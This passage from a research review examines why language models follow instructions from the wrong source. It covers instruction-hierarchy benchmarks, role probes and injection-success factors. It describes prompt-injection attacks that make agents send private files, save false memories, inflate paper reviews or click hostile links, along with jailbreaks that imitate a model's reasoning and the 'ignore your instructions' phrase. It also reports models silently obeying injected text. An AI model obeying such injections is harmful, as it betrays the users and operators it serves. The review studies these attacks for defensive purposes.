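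### Separating position, role and label

These benchmarks can't show why a model ignores its system message. A system message comes first, carries the system role tag and usually reads like a policy, and any of these could affect the result. Laddha and colleagues built a benchmark called WhoWins that keeps each instruction's text the same while separately varying its position in the prompt, the role tag on its message, and its label. The label is a line of ordinary text that names the instruction's source, for example by announcing an operator's policy.

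WhoWins has 1,080 scenarios of five types: which tool to call first, where to save a file, what format to use, in what order to run three steps, and whether to carry out an action. Claude Opus 5 wrote the scenarios one at a time, and the researchers reviewed them. They tried to make every option equally reasonable so that a model wouldn't choose one on its merits. A program checks which option the reply followed, so the scoring doesn't depend on another language model's judgement.

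They tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Five were from the Qwen 3 family (0.6B to 14B parameters), seven from Qwen 3.5 (0.8B to 122B) and two from gpt-oss (20B and 120B). They ran each Qwen model with and without a chain of thought, while gpt-oss always writes one. This gave 26 configurations and 1,887,356 scored replies. Unless noted otherwise, the percentages below are shares of decided replies, meaning those that followed one of the competing instructions.

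### One message or several

When two conflicting lines shared a message, the model usually followed the first. Laddha and colleagues put a user's line and a saved note into the message that stated the task, and the model followed whichever came first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the configuration. When they gave each line its own message, the model followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. The rate fell in every configuration, by 20 to 61 percentage points. Order also mattered in the system message, where the model followed the second of two lines only 11% to 36% of the time.

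The order of separate messages affected some model families more than others. When the user's line, the tool result and the saved note conflicted and appeared in different orders, Qwen 3 followed the later line 69% to 89% of the time, Qwen 3.5 60% to 81% and gpt-oss 51% to 58%. Order therefore had little effect on gpt-oss.

This complicates the advice to keep outside text in a separate message. Separation should help a model that respects role tags, but a model that mostly follows the latest message might do better if the outside text came after the developer's instruction in the same message. Nobody should rely on this without testing, because the lines in WhoWins were short and harmless.

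The position of the task also matters. On Qwen 3, the later line's advantage was 17 to 29 points smaller when both lines came before the task. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a line after the task as a correction to it. Tool output normally comes after the user's request, so this tendency would make a model more likely to follow any instruction hidden in that output.

### Does the system role protect an instruction?

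Laddha and colleagues also tested conflicts between an operator's instruction, placed first in the system message (or the developer message on gpt-oss), and a later instruction from the user, a tool or a saved note. Qwen 3 models followed the operator in 6% to 17% of these conflicts, and Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%. The smaller gpt-oss model did so in 63% and the larger one in 76%. These higher rates fit OpenAI's training of gpt-oss to rank the system above the developer and the developer above the user. But gpt-oss also uses a different chat format, which could contribute to the difference, and the comparison includes only two gpt-oss models.

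The gpt-oss figures look better partly because they leave out undecided replies. Across nearly all the experiments, the larger model took no action in 18% of replies and the smaller in 23%, mostly because they asked for missing information. If undecided replies count as not following the operator, the larger model followed the operator 51% of the time and the smaller 35%, compared with about 30% for Qwen3.5-122B. Only the larger gpt-oss model still has a clear lead over the best Qwen models.

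To isolate the effect of the role tag, the researchers compared the operator's line in a real system message with the same text, including its label, in a user message. Both versions came first in the conversation. If models prioritised text with the system tag, the real system message should have done at least as well. In tool-calling and file-saving tasks, it did worse in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 points.

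This result could come from the system tag weakening the operator's line or from the line's position relative to the list of available tools, and the experiment can't separate the two. All three families' chat formats put that list in the system or developer turn, so the line sat next to it in one version and after it in the other. In format tasks, which don't involve task tools, no configuration showed a clear drop.

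In other tests, the role raised the operator's share of wins with gpt-oss by 11 to 14 points in format tasks and by 19 to 26 points in tasks about the order of steps or declining an action. When the operator's line came last, it won 88% of conflicts if it was in a real developer message, but only 54% to 63% if it was labelled text.

Moving the system message to the end also helped on Qwen 3, by 20 to 48 points, but the model then followed the operator's instructions in most conflicts in only three of ten configurations. Qwen 3.5's format doesn't allow a late system message. Moving the policy is a limited fix because an outsider's text can also arrive late.

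The operator's advantage on gpt-oss shrank in more realistic prompts. For 50 scenarios, Laddha and colleagues embedded each instruction in text that a real agent might see, such as an operator's prompt of about 200 words or a page of saved notes. The operator's share of wins fell from 85% to 70% on the larger gpt-oss model and from 76% to 46% on the smaller. It also fell from 47% to 15% on Qwen3.5-122B without a chain of thought, but rose on several other Qwen configurations. The declines may have occurred because the operator's policy was now one sentence in the middle of a long prompt instead of standing alone.

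### Telling the model which instruction ranks higher

A developer could try telling the model which instruction ranks higher. Laddha and colleagues gave two conflicting instructions priority numbers from 1 to 6 and added a system rule to follow the one with the lower number. Without a chain of thought, the smallest model in each Qwen family followed the rule about 51% of the time, no better than chance. Qwen3.5-122B followed it 76% of the time without a chain of thought and 95% with one. Qwen3.5-27B with a chain of thought did best, at 98.5%, and the two gpt-oss models scored 92% and 94%.

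Counting undecided replies again lowers the results considerably. Over all usable replies, Qwen3.5-27B's figure drops from 98.5% to 87%, and the smaller gpt-oss model's drops from 92% to 48%. No configuration kept even two priority levels in order in at least 95% of usable replies. Some of these failures would be safe in practice, since a model that asks a question instead of acting has not obeyed the wrong instruction. Still, a written ranking is not reliable enough for a rule that must always hold.

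### Conflicts between more than two instructions

An agent may face several conflicting instructions at once, and tests with two at a time can't always predict what it will do. Laddha and colleagues illustrate this with three instructions, A, B and C, and two imaginary models. Each model picks a ranking of the instructions at random, with the probabilities below, and follows the highest-ranked instruction present.

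| Order of preference | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 20% |
| B, A, C | 20% | 50% |
| C, B, A | 30% | 0% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 30% |

Both models follow instruction A over B half the time, and follow either one over C 70% of the time, so tests with only two instructions can't distinguish the models, however many are run. When all three instructions are present, though, model 1 follows A most often and model 2 follows B.

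Two-way tests would be enough if models obeyed Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Each instruction $i$ would then have a fixed strength $v_i$, and its chance of winning among a set $S$ would be

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}$$

In the example, strengths of 7, 7 and 3 match the two-way results exactly. With those strengths, A and B should each win 41% of the three-way conflicts and C should win 18%, but neither model matches this prediction.

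For the real models, the researchers fitted forecasts to the results of conflicts between two instructions, then tested them on conflicts between three or five. Adding a strength for each source to a forecast based on order improved predictions for both gpt-oss models and 10 of 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but only 3 of 10 Qwen 3 configurations. Adding the task's position improved predictions in every configuration. Even a forecast that used the observed results for each set of sources in each order correctly predicted the winner in only 44% to 70% of replies. Much of the outcome therefore depends on the particular task and on chance, so a developer who tests a conflict once learns little about the next one.

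### Do models mention the conflict?

At most 2.9% of decided replies to two-way conflicts in WhoWins flagged the conflict or hedged. Laddha and colleagues searched the final answers for fixed keyword patterns, which may have missed unusual wordings. They didn't search the chains of thought. In the larger tests, models sometimes named a conflict. For example, in a five-way conflict over which tool to use, Qwen3.5-27B listed all five competing instructions and chose the user's, which it called the most immediate and explicit.

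Geng and colleagues found more acknowledgements of conflicts in their older models, from 0.1% of responses for Qwen to 20% for Llama 70B. Acknowledging a conflict did not always lead to the right choice. When Llama 70B acknowledged one, it followed the system's constraint 31% of the time and the user's 38%. GPT-4o almost never followed the user's constraint in such cases, but about half the time it followed neither.

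Most replies give no sign of a conflict, so a person who receives an ordinary-looking answer can't tell that the model dropped one of their instructions. They also couldn't tell if an injection had changed the answer without causing any visible action.

### What harmless conflicts can't show

WhoWins measures what steers a model's choice, not how often attacks succeed. Nobody in its scenarios is trying to deceive the model, and the tool result is a configuration the agent asked for, so following it might be reasonable. A real attacker often wants something the user would not. This might make a model more suspicious, but the attacker can also keep changing the text until it works. Real attacks could therefore succeed more or less often than these results suggest.

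The benchmark also covers only three families of open-weight models. Commercial services may add system prompts and process inputs in ways that outsiders can't see. Most of the benchmark's instructions are one line long, and all are in English.

### Instructions in tool output

McCauley and colleagues address the security question more directly by testing instructions in tool output separately. One part of their benchmark tests conflicts between the system prompt and the user, and the other tests conflicts between the user and tool output. The first version, from July 2026, has 2,336 scenarios based on 44 kinds of constraint. Many of the tool scenarios use a fixed conversation in which the tool has already replied. Others use a simulated coding agent, shop assistant or health support agent. To do its job, the agent must read a document that contains the conflicting instruction.

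A model passes a tool conflict if it doesn't follow the instruction in the tool output. It doesn't have to finish the user's task, because stopping to warn the user is a sensible response. This rule could reward models that refuse to continue, so McCauley and colleagues later checked 10,000 of the passes. A language model judged the user's task fully complete in 79% of them and substantially complete in another 17%.

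The table gives the share of conflicts that some of the 37 model variants passed in the July version.

| Model | System against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 96.9% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1% | 78.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 79.1% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 64.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 52.9% | 64.2% |
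| Average of all 37 | 85.4% | 68.6% |

Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 scored almost equally well when the user contradicted the system, but their scores differed by 32 points when the conflicting instructions were in tool output. McCauley and colleagues conclude that obeying the system over the user is not a reliable sign that a model will resist instructions in tool output.

The two abilities are still related. Their scores have a correlation of 0.83 in a revised version of the benchmark, with 2,688 scenarios and five runs on each of 32 model configurations. The revised conclusion is that doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the other. Someone who ranked models by how well they obey the system prompt would get their order on the other ability roughly right, but could badly misjudge a model like Grok 4.20.

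Recency might explain some failures on tool output, since the tool's instruction arrives after the user's request. Qwen 3 235B failed 93% of the tool conflicts, and the smaller Qwen 3 models in WhoWins mostly followed the latest message. But recency can't be the whole explanation, because the user's request also comes after the system prompt, and Qwen 3 235B passed most of the conflicts between those two.

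Models resisted drastic instructions more often than subtle ones. In the July version, they resisted instructions to close support tickets in bulk 97% of the time and instructions to make unrequested purchases 88% of the time. They resisted only about half of the instructions to add a disclaimer or slightly change a fact. McCauley and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made models wary of drastic actions. Small changes can still do harm, because a user is less likely to notice one wrong detail than an unexpected purchase.

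Warnings in the system prompt affected some models much more than others. In the revised version, a detailed warning about instructions in tool output raised the average pass rate from 63% to 76%. Grok 4.20 improved from 31% to 89%, but Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35%.

Models also responded differently to the way the tool output presented its instruction. The average pass rate was 75% for the plainest presentation and 64% for the most elaborate, but Grok 4.20 did better against the most elaborate (77%) than the plainest (51%). A test that used only one presentation could therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

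## Why do models obey text they were given only as data?

A model that follows an instruction in tool output may have failed to identify the passage as tool output, or it may have identified it correctly and followed the instruction anyway. In the first case, developers need to make the source of each passage clearer to the model, but in the second the model already has that information and doesn't act on it.

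### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps the two apart. They treat the model as a function $g$ with two inputs, instructions and data, whose output is a probability distribution over answers. Take a task $s$, some data $d$ and an unrelated extra request $x$. The separation score is

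$$\operatorname{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\Big[D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)\Big]$$

where $+$ joins two pieces of text and $D$ measures how much two distributions differ. In the first term the extra request is in the data, where the model should only process it. In the second it is in the instructions, where the model should carry it out. A model that separates the two well gives very different answers in these cases, so its score is high. A model that simply joins its two inputs receives the same text both times and scores zero.

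Nobody can compute this for a real model, because there are too many possible answers. The practical version therefore checks the answer for a single word. In one example, the model must judge the sentiment of a sentence about a failed product launch, and the data also contain a question about what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has almost certainly answered the question instead of treating it as text to analyse. Among the requests that the model answers when they are in the instructions, the practical score is the share that it leaves unanswered when they are in the data.

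Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 requests when they are in the instructions, and 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. It doesn't answer the other 20 in the data, so its score is 20/80, or 25%. Model B answers only 10 requests in the instructions and one of those 10 in the data, so it scores 90%. Model B looks much safer mainly because it rarely answers anything. Zverev and colleagues therefore also report utility, the share of requests that a model answers when they are in the instructions, which is 80% for model A and 10% for model B.

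Zverev and colleagues tested nine models on 9,160 combinations of task, data and request. Scores ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Gemma 2B, whose utility was only 36.7%. GPT-4 scored 20.8%. Several models judged the sentiment correctly and then answered the question about crows too. The researchers suspect that smaller models often scored higher because they struggled to do two tasks at once.

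These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and they may have understated models' ability to separate instructions from data even at the time. The test put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask. When the prompt stated which part was data, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had helped to write the test. Adversarial training has since improved models' resistance to prompt injection, and *ASIDE* (Zverev, 2026) reports that changing the model's architecture substantially improved separation.

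The score measures behaviour, so it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. A model that answers the question about crows may have mistaken it for an instruction, or may have recognised it as data and answered anyway.

### How role probes work

To see which it is, Ye and colleagues looked inside the model with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state of a token, the probe calculates the probability of each role $r$ as

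$$P(r \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_r \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{\mathbf{w}_{r'} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_{r'}}}$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}_r$ and the constant $b_r$ come from training the probe, while the language model stays unchanged. In effect, this training finds a direction in the space of hidden states for each role. If such a simple classifier succeeds, the model holds information about the roles in an accessible form, but that alone doesn't show that the model uses it.

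To train these probes, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each of five tags: system, user, chain of thought, assistant and tool. They trained the probe only on the hidden states of the passage, excluding the tag's own tokens, and added filler text so that the probe couldn't infer the role from position. Because the five copies contained the same words, the probe could tell them apart only by each tag's effect on the hidden states of the text after it. Real conversations would have been poor training data because text under a user tag usually also sounds like a user, so a probe might learn to recognise questions and requests and ignore the tag's effect.

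They call the resulting probabilities Userness, Toolness and so on. A token has 80% Userness if the probe calculates from its hidden state an 80% probability that it is text under a user tag.

### When the tags are missing or wrong

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, processed by gpt-oss-20b. This was a useful check because the probes had never been trained on conversations. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning averaged 85% on the chain-of-thought measure, while the user's messages averaged 3% and the model's answers 5%.

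The researchers then removed all the tags. A probe that had learned only the effect of tags should have detected little, but the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation under a user tag, the reasoning scored 85% and its Userness was only 2%. The way the text was written apparently moved the hidden states in the same direction as a real tag would, and more strongly.

They repeated the test on 200 conversations with four open models, this time moving the users' messages under a tool tag, which resembles an indirect injection. If the tag determined the role, Userness would fall to about zero.

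| Model | Userness under the user tag | Userness under the tool tag | Toolness under the tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points, leaving it at 76% to 88%. It affected the models' own answers even less, and they scored 85% to 98% as assistant text under a tool tag.

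The data support a weaker claim than Ye and colleagues' conclusion that, inside the model, sounding like a role is indistinguishable from having it. A linear probe reads only the directions it has found, and a model might record the true tag in other directions or in a form that no linear probe can read. The four models tested have only 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent roles differently.

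Behavioural evidence also suggests that tags still matter. When the operator's instruction came last in WhoWins, gpt-oss followed it far more often in a real developer message than as labelled text. The two results should have been much closer if these models treated labels and tags the same way.

### Does the confusion cause the obedience?

The evidence that style affects behaviour comes from Ye and colleagues, who compared jailbreaks that included an imitation of the model's own reasoning with versions that made the same argument in ordinary prose. Across six OpenAI models, the average success rate was 61% with the imitation and 10% with ordinary prose.

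The probes showed a matching change in gpt-oss-20b. The imitations averaged 79% on the chain-of-thought measure, higher than the model's genuine reasoning at 68%. When worded in ordinary prose, they averaged 29%, and the probe mostly classed them as user text. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the model wasn't being persuaded by the content.

The researchers changed the style and kept the argument, so this is good evidence that style causes the attack to succeed. It's weaker evidence that role confusion explains the effect, because rewriting a text can change other things a model responds to, such as how confident the text sounds. A more direct test would alter the model's internal representation of the role without changing the words.

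Ye and colleagues tested indirect injection in 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b. The agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file elsewhere. The researchers kept the command the same but varied the text around it, which changed the command's average Userness. The attack succeeded in 2% of the trials with the lowest Userness and 70% of those with the highest.

The surrounding text sometimes claimed to come from a particular source, which might raise the odds of success for reasons unrelated to Userness. The researchers therefore controlled for the claimed source in a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of success. The coefficient for Userness was 6.01, so a rise of ten percentage points in Userness was associated with odds about 1.8 times as high ($e^{0.601} \approx 1.8$).

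This is still a correlation, and it comes from one model and one command. Something else about the surrounding text could have raised both Userness and obedience. The case for role confusion as a cause is therefore stronger for jailbreaks than for the indirect injections that threaten an email assistant.

### Position as a shortcut

A model might also infer a passage's role from where it appears. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found two such shortcuts by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to treat the system message as instructions and the user's message as data. They trained it on about 2,300 harmless examples and tested it on attacks, so it could not do well just by memorising them.

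The first shortcut was to identify instructions by the type of task. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's answers stayed largely the same. It had apparently learned to treat certain tasks, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem but exposed a second shortcut.

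The model now gave priority to text near the start of the prompt. In one test, it was told to check whether the user's message contained a password. It resisted every attack when this instruction came first, but fewer than half when a few harmless general sentences came before it. The content of those sentences might have distracted the model, so Wang and colleagues also isolated the effect of position by changing only the numbers that mark each token's place in the prompt. As they moved the instruction's numbers further from the start, the model gradually stopped giving it priority.

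Ye and colleagues later found a matching pattern inside gpt-oss-20b. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens in. That message scored about 5% Systemness on the probe, while untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100%. They regard position as another cue from which the model infers a role, so this result extends their theory.

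The same probes also helped to predict ordinary failures of the instruction hierarchy. On 160 prompts in which the user contradicted the system prompt, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length. The AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

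However, position can't explain every failure. In WhoWins, Qwen 3 models usually followed a later instruction over the operator's opening one, the opposite of a preference for early text. A model's positional shortcut, if it learns one, probably depends on how its developer trained it.

### Models that detect an injection and still follow it

Several recent studies suggest that models often do carry a signal that something is wrong. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on an agent's hidden states to detect an injection in its latest tool result, whether or not the agent obeyed it. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read.

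The eight models ranged from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, some much larger than those Ye and colleagues probed. The probes' AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 on kinds of task, attack and system prompt absent from their training data, with 0.977 for the largest model, Kimi K3. The signal was just as clear when the attack worked. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers searched for rewritten injections that would succeed against it, and the probe detected these with an AUROC of 0.999.

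Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap. They examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B in 634 turns where the probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47.0% of them the model recognised the risk but took no defensive action, and in another 30.9% it never discussed the risk. These figures don't measure how many attacks succeeded, because a non-defensive action is not always harmful.

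When the probe detected an injection, the researchers added a short passage of reasoning about injections before the model continued, and the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2% to 2.9%. Adding the passage at every turn, without consulting the probe, lowered it nearly as much, to 3.6%. The experiment shows that explicit reasoning helps, but not that the model was using the signal the probe had found, since the added passage itself raised the possibility of an injection.

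These findings may be compatible with those of Ye and colleagues, despite seeming to contradict them, because the two groups took measurements at different points in the prompt. Ye and colleagues measured the hidden states of the command's own tokens, while Dong and colleagues measured the state after the model had read the whole prompt, just before it started its answer. A model could represent a command as something a user would write and still encode, by the end of the prompt, that a tool result contained an instruction.

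The models' own answers support this reading. Dong and colleagues tested 128 possible descriptions of what their probes were detecting by measuring how strongly each model agreed with each one. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. The plain statement that a prompt injection risk was present was not the best match for any model. So the signal may often indicate only that the tool output contains an instruction, not whether the model should obey it.

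### Changing the signal inside the model

A probe can find a signal that has no effect on behaviour, so changing the signal and observing the model's behaviour is a stronger test. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, first checked that small models represent whether a command is an instruction or data. They placed the same command in messages that asked the model either to carry it out or to summarise it, with and without quotation marks. The probes distinguished the two roles with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when the link between quotation marks and role was reversed from training. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51.

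They then took pairs of requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator, and copied part of the hidden state from one into the other. If $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction that separates instructions from data, $\mathbf{h}$ the original state and $\mathbf{h}^D$ the state from the other request, the new state is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{d}\mathbf{d}^{\top}(\mathbf{h}^D - \mathbf{h})$$

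This exchanges only the component along $\mathbf{d}$. In Qwen2.5 7B, the exchange never changed which tool the model chose at the layers tested up to layer 16, although the role was readable before the exchange began to have an effect. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. Exchanging everything except that component changed the choice in only 4% to 7% of cases.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks that the role signal controls behaviour, because both requests in each pair were genuine instructions that needed different tools. The direction must therefore also carry information about the choice of tool, at least in the later layers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows sensitivity along the direction but doesn't isolate the role.

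Yu and colleagues' results on real attacks give less support to a simple role account. In AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, where 34.6% of attacks succeeded, reducing the component along the role direction made almost no difference. Intervening along a direction calculated from the difference between hijacked and resisted runs in the same workspace lowered the rate to 21.2%. The second intervention therefore changed something in the model other than the distinction between instructions and data. But Yu and colleagues defined that distinction by the wording of the request, and nobody has reported the same experiment with Ye and colleagues' tag-based directions.

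The directions that worked were also specific to one source of text. One calculated from tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks in similar outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had little effect on attacks through Slack messages or the agent's stored memory. If a single internal signal marked text as authoritative, a direction calculated from one source should have worked better on the others than it did.

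*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) used a related method. It took a model that was complying with an attack and replaced its hidden state with the average state from runs in which the model resisted. The paper reports that the mechanism behind compliance occupies only a few directions in the hidden state. This is compatible with role confusion, but also with the model identifying the text's role correctly and compliance arising at a later stage of processing.

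### Attention to the injected text

To follow an injected instruction, a model has to draw on it when producing its answer, so an attack might succeed by pulling attention away from the user's request. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared this explanation with several others on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B, using 2,000 attacks on each model and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same layout. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacks from harmless prompts, separately for successful and failed attacks.

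| What the method measures | Qwen, succeeded | Qwen, failed | Gemma, succeeded | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shifting away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Dong and colleagues' signal of exposure | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Resemblance of outside text to system text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attack-related concepts in the hidden states | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
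| General difference between clean and injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention separated successful attacks from harmless prompts best on both models. The last two methods, which look for signs that an injection is present, did better on the attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model can easily recognise and so reject an obvious injection, while a subtler one may influence the answer without triggering much recognition. If so, recognising an injection does help a model resist it, though not reliably.

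They also cite a study by Qin and colleagues that makes the same distinction. A probe trained to detect the presence of an injection did so perfectly, but its AUROC for predicting which attacks would succeed was only 0.707. A probe trained to predict success reached 0.953.

The comparison doesn't show that attention is a better explanation than role confusion. Gupta and Tembey adapted the role probes to measure Systemness, whereas Ye and colleagues' agent test used Userness. Gupta and Tembey also added attacks that had been strengthened until they succeeded, which may have favoured some methods. A more basic problem is that a model about to carry out an instruction will attend to it, so high attention may be part of obeying rather than the reason for it.

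*IterInject* (2026) reports a more direct test, which blocked attention to the injected text in Qwen3.5-27B. Blocking it in the middle-to-late layers reversed 32% of 28 successful attacks, compared with 14% for the early layers and 11% for the last ones. Attention in the middle-to-late layers therefore matters, but about two-thirds of the attacks still worked without it, perhaps because other layers had already passed the information on.

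Attention and role confusion could also be two stages of one process. A model might first represent a command in a web page as a user's request, then attend to it as it would to a real one. None of the experiments covered here changed the perceived role and then measured whether attention changed too.

### Do models resist only by memorising attacks?

Ye and colleagues argue that to resist an injection, a model must either perceive the text's true role or recognise the attack from training. Their probes suggest that role perception is poor, so they conclude that current models rely on memorised attacks. If they are right, a model will stay vulnerable to any attack unlike those it saw in training.

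The best support comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues on GPT-3.5. They gave it system prompts with rules about what to refuse, then added an instruction to ignore those rules, either in the user's message or in the system message itself. A model that distinguishes between roles should refuse in the first case and comply more often in the second. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the instruction was in the user's message and 74% of the time when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning on data meant to teach the instruction hierarchy, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time.

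The fine-tuned model had become almost insensitive to where the instruction came from. It seems to have learned to refuse whenever such an instruction appeared, which an ordinary benchmark would have scored as near-perfect security. The result shows that training can produce memorisation, but not that it always does, because the experiment used one old model and training data built from a reconstruction of OpenAI's method.

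Ye and colleagues also point out that persistent attackers defeat models with near-perfect benchmark scores. This doesn't favour memorisation as the explanation, because a model that does distinguish roles, but imperfectly, would also fail against someone who kept searching for gaps.

Dong and colleagues' results make pure memorisation less likely. They trained a probe for GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion parameters, on a single combination of attack, task type and system prompt, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.944 on unfamiliar attacks and tasks. The signal was also present in versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B that had not yet been trained to act as assistants, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. It therefore can't come only from attacks learned in safety training, although these models' earlier training data may have included web text about prompt injection. The knowledge–action gap shows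 that even when the signal generalises to new attacks, the model may not resist them.

Besides perception and memorisation, a model could resist an injection by detecting that the request is unrelated to its task. Summarising an encyclopaedia article does not require sending anyone a private file, whatever the request sounds like and whether or not it resembles a known attack. This would fail against injections that fit the task, such as an instruction to include a wrong detail in the summary.

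Harmless conflicts test memorisation better than attacks do, because they don't resemble anything a model would have learned to resist. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted nearly all the instructions in McCauley and colleagues' tool tests, including the harmless ones. Memorised attacks are unlikely to explain this, unless the models' training included very similar conflicts. On average, though, models resisted subtle instructions less often than drastic ones, which is what memorisation or a general tendency to avoid dangerous actions would produce.

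Memorisation is therefore a plausible explanation for many weaker models but a doubtful one for the strongest. Ye and colleagues could not probe GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 because outsiders cannot access their hidden states. Wang and colleagues' comparison works without that access, since it only requires giving a model the same instruction from two sources and checking whether it obeys the source with authority.

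## Which features of an injected text make it more likely to succeed?

If a model's response to a passage depends partly on the passage's style and position, changing either should change how often an injection succeeds, even when the request stays the same. Collections of real attacks and rankings of strategies from public attack competitions can't isolate the effect of any one feature, because attackers change many features at once. More informative experiments keep the request fixed and change only its wording, its position, the number of copies or the page element that carries it.

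Depending on the experiment, success can mean a false memory, a better review score, a click or a tool call, so the rates below can be compared within a study but not between studies.

### Wording

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that remember facts about their users between conversations. The attacker puts text in a document to make the assistant save a false fact, such as a preference for a certain brand, which can then influence later conversations. The researchers wrote 20 versions of the text by combining five registers, ranging from a direct request to an indirect hint, with four structures. The text either imitated the marker that ends a document, added a closing remark, did both or did neither. They ran each version on 30 test cases with each of three models, for a total of 1,800 trials, with no defence in place. The table gives the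 share of trials in which the model saved the false fact.

| Register | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to save the fact | 95.8% | 97.5% | 24.2% |
| Urgent or authoritative | 94.2% | 97.5% | 14.2% |
| Conversational request | 56.7% | 72.5% | 23.3% |
| Brief note | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Indirect hint | 3.3% | 8.3% | 0% |

Structure made little difference. On every model, the average success rates for the four structures were within five percentage points of each other. However, structure could not have changed the averages much on Kimi and GPT-5.4, because two registers nearly always worked on those models and two nearly always failed. With the conversational request, Kimi's success rate ranged from 47% (14 of 30) to 73% (22 of 30) depending on the structure, but the largest of several gaps can easily be that wide by chance.

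The registers differ in clarity as well as tone, and clarity may explain much of the effect. A hint doesn't clearly ask the assistant to save anything, so an assistant could reasonably read it as a remark in the document. Urgency seems to have added nothing, since the direct request did at least as well as the urgent one on all three models.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested language models as reviewers of research papers. They added an instruction to each paper, invisible to human readers, that asked for a favourable review. They compared versions of the attack on Gemini 3 Flash by counting how often the score rose among papers that the model had originally scored below 8 out of 10. The percentages imply about 80 papers per version.

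Success ranged from 37% to 100% across five wordings, but most of them made different requests, such as for a particular score or for no criticism. Only two made the same request in nearly the same words, and one of these began by telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. The score rose for 73% of papers with that instruction and 85% without it. This difference of about nine papers is too small to show that the instruction makes the injection less effective, but there is no sign that it helps.

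*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison. The researchers gave agents 18 tasks on copies of six popular websites and injected text meant to make the agents click through to a hostile site. They combined seven principles of human persuasion with five methods of manipulating language models and tested every combination on every task, so each method had the same number of trials. The injections succeeded in 948 of 3,780 runs on six models, or 25%.

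Dividing the successes for each method by its 756 runs gives these rates:

| Method of manipulation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Suffixes designed to steer the model | 31% |
| Imitated reasoning steps | 30% |
| Repeated examples of compliance | 30% |
| Role-play or storytelling | 20% |
| Telling the model to ignore its instructions | 15% |

Ye and colleagues' account of style and role confusion would predict the strong result for imitated reasoning. The weak result for the last method matches the Gemini test. Developers have had since 2022 to train models against that phrase, which would explain why it now does badly.

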